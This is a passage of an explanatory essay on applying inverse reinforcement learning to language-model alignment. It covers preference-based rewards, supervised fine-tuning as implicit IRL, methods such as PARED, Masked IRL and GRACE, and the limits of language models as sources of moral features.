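Developers of language models usually infer rewards from people's judgements of a model's responses instead of from people's own behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an annotator picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers train a reward model, usually a neural network, to score each response, assuming that annotators choose between the two according to the Boltzmann rule. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses with high scores. According to *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026), preference judgements and automatic checkers currently supply the rewards for reinforcement learning, while developers typically use demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict an expert's response.

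People's comparisons of responses can capture moral judgements that their demonstrations would miss. Someone may recognise a kind letter of condolence without being able to write one, and a driver who speeds can still prefer an answer that advises against speeding. Annotators can also compare two bad responses, which experts would rarely demonstrate. Automatic checkers are less help with moral matters than with arithmetic, because a program cannot check whether a letter is kind.

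The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that preference data became the most widely used kind of subjective feedback largely because it is practical to collect at scale. It also notes that the judgements are noisy and ambiguous, that good ones are expensive, and that sharing data with annotators can compromise privacy. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, adds that a preference may be superficial or fleeting, and that developers sometimes use preferences generated by other language models. Li also cites experiments by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half of the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference can't explain.

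A comparison also leaves out the reason for the choice, as a driving record does. One annotator may prefer a response because it is honest, and another may prefer it because it is short, but both choices raise the response's score.

### Applying IRL to text

For a language model, the state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. The outcome of each action is certain because the new state is the old text plus the token. In this respect, IRL is easier to apply to writing than to merging into traffic.

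*Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions and without discounting, supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to a form of IRL. A model that learns to predict expert responses therefore also learns a reward implicitly. The formula that Cao and colleagues derived suggests what this reward looks like. With no discounting and λ set to 1, the reward for adding token a to text s is

log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′)

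where s′ is the text with the token added. Over a whole response, the values of V cancel except at the two ends. If the value after the last token is zero, the total is the log-probability of the response plus a constant for the prompt. A response that the experts are three times as likely to write gets a reward that is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1.

*Beyond Imitation* recovers a reward for every token, measured against a baseline, and uses it to train the fine-tuned model further by reinforcement learning. The reward is useful for training, but its total over a response reflects only how likely the experts are to write that response, not why they would write it. If experts often open with a compliment, the reward will favour compliments whether the experts are kind or just following a convention.

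Wiliński and colleagues learn an explicit reward instead. Their method, PARED, describes each response by a small set of features and trains a simple classifier to tell expert demonstrations from the language model's responses. The reward favours responses that look like the experts'. In the version that uses reinforcement learning, the model trains on this reward while the classifier keeps learning to tell the model's new responses from the experts', a loop similar to the one in Abbeel and Ng's highway algorithm.

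They report improvements both for a model without supervised fine-tuning and for one that had already been fine-tuned. The reward also helped when they used it only to choose among finished responses. In another experiment, a single model learned to adapt its responses to different audiences' preferences. Having few features makes the reward easy to interpret, but also means it can't reward qualities those features don't capture. For example, if the features measured only length and politeness, a lie would score as well as a truthful response of the same length and politeness.

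Researchers can also use IRL to study language models and the rewards used to train them. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) says that the reward functions behind current models are opaque, which makes it hard to judge whether the models are safe. It presents IRL as a way to probe them, and cites *Imitating Language via Scalable IRL*, by Wulfmeier and colleagues, and *Insights from the Inverse*, by Joselowitz and colleagues, in support. A language model is in some ways a better subject for IRL than a person, because researchers can test it in as many situations as they like, including unpleasant ones.

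### Language as a source of features

In all the moral experiments in games and simulations, people chose the features. Language models might be able to choose them instead, in line with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' suggestion that such models could help infer values.

*Masked IRL* (2025) combines demonstrations with spoken or written instructions. A language model uses both to identify which parts of the state matter, and training penalises the reward function for responding to the rest. If someone shows a household robot a route and says "don't wake the baby", the language model could mark the distance to the nursery as relevant and the colour of the carpet as irrelevant, even if every demonstrated route avoided blue carpets. If the person only says "be careful", the language model can use the demonstrated route to clarify the instruction.

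In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the whole reward function as code. The method generates many versions, keeps those that best explain the expert's trajectories, and revises them. It learned accurate rewards for simulated robots, a small world with written instructions, and tasks on Android phones. People can read the code and object to a particular line, which partly answers Arnold and colleagues' complaint that IRL leaves no explicit rule to correct.

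Neither method was designed for moral problems, but there is reason to think language would help with those too. Li discusses what philosophers call thick concepts, such as "cruel" and "honest", which both describe and evaluate an act. Whether they apply often depends on intentions and circumstances that a list of positions and speeds leaves out. A language model could also recognise that an onion in one game plays the same role as money in another, a match that Oliveira and colleagues made by hand.

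However, an analyst can't tell from a feature's name, even a good one, how much weight a person gives it. The learner in the Shanghai simulation had the right features, correctly named, but still confused sustainability with efficiency. A language model might predict that most drivers care more about time than fuel, but this would be an assumption about people in general, not something learned from the driver. The recording may also omit the relevant fact. A model can't mark a colleague's embarrassment as relevant if the data contain only who spoke and for how long.

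It is also unclear how consistently language models apply moral concepts. Li cites a 2025 paper by Khan and colleagues, which found that the results of surveys of models' cultural values can change with how researchers ask the questions. In a 2024 study by Rozen and colleagues, models showed a coherent set of values only when the prompt gave them a personality. Khamassi and colleagues found in the same year that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot could identify values such as human dignity in straightforward cases, but failed in ambiguous ones that required understanding intentions and causes. The models in the 2024 studies are several generations old, and newer ones may do better. The survey result is harder to dismiss because it concerns the method of measurement as well as the models.

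Even if a model is consistent, its moral vocabulary has to come from someone. Li describes a study by Bergman and colleagues in which people from historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI, and some of their rules differed from the developers'. Professions also differ. Nurses and physicians share principles such as respect for a patient's autonomy, but nurses may focus more on the whole person and physicians more on the diagnosis. A language model asked which features of a hospital visit matter might list the test results and the treatment but omit whether anyone sat down to talk to the patient.
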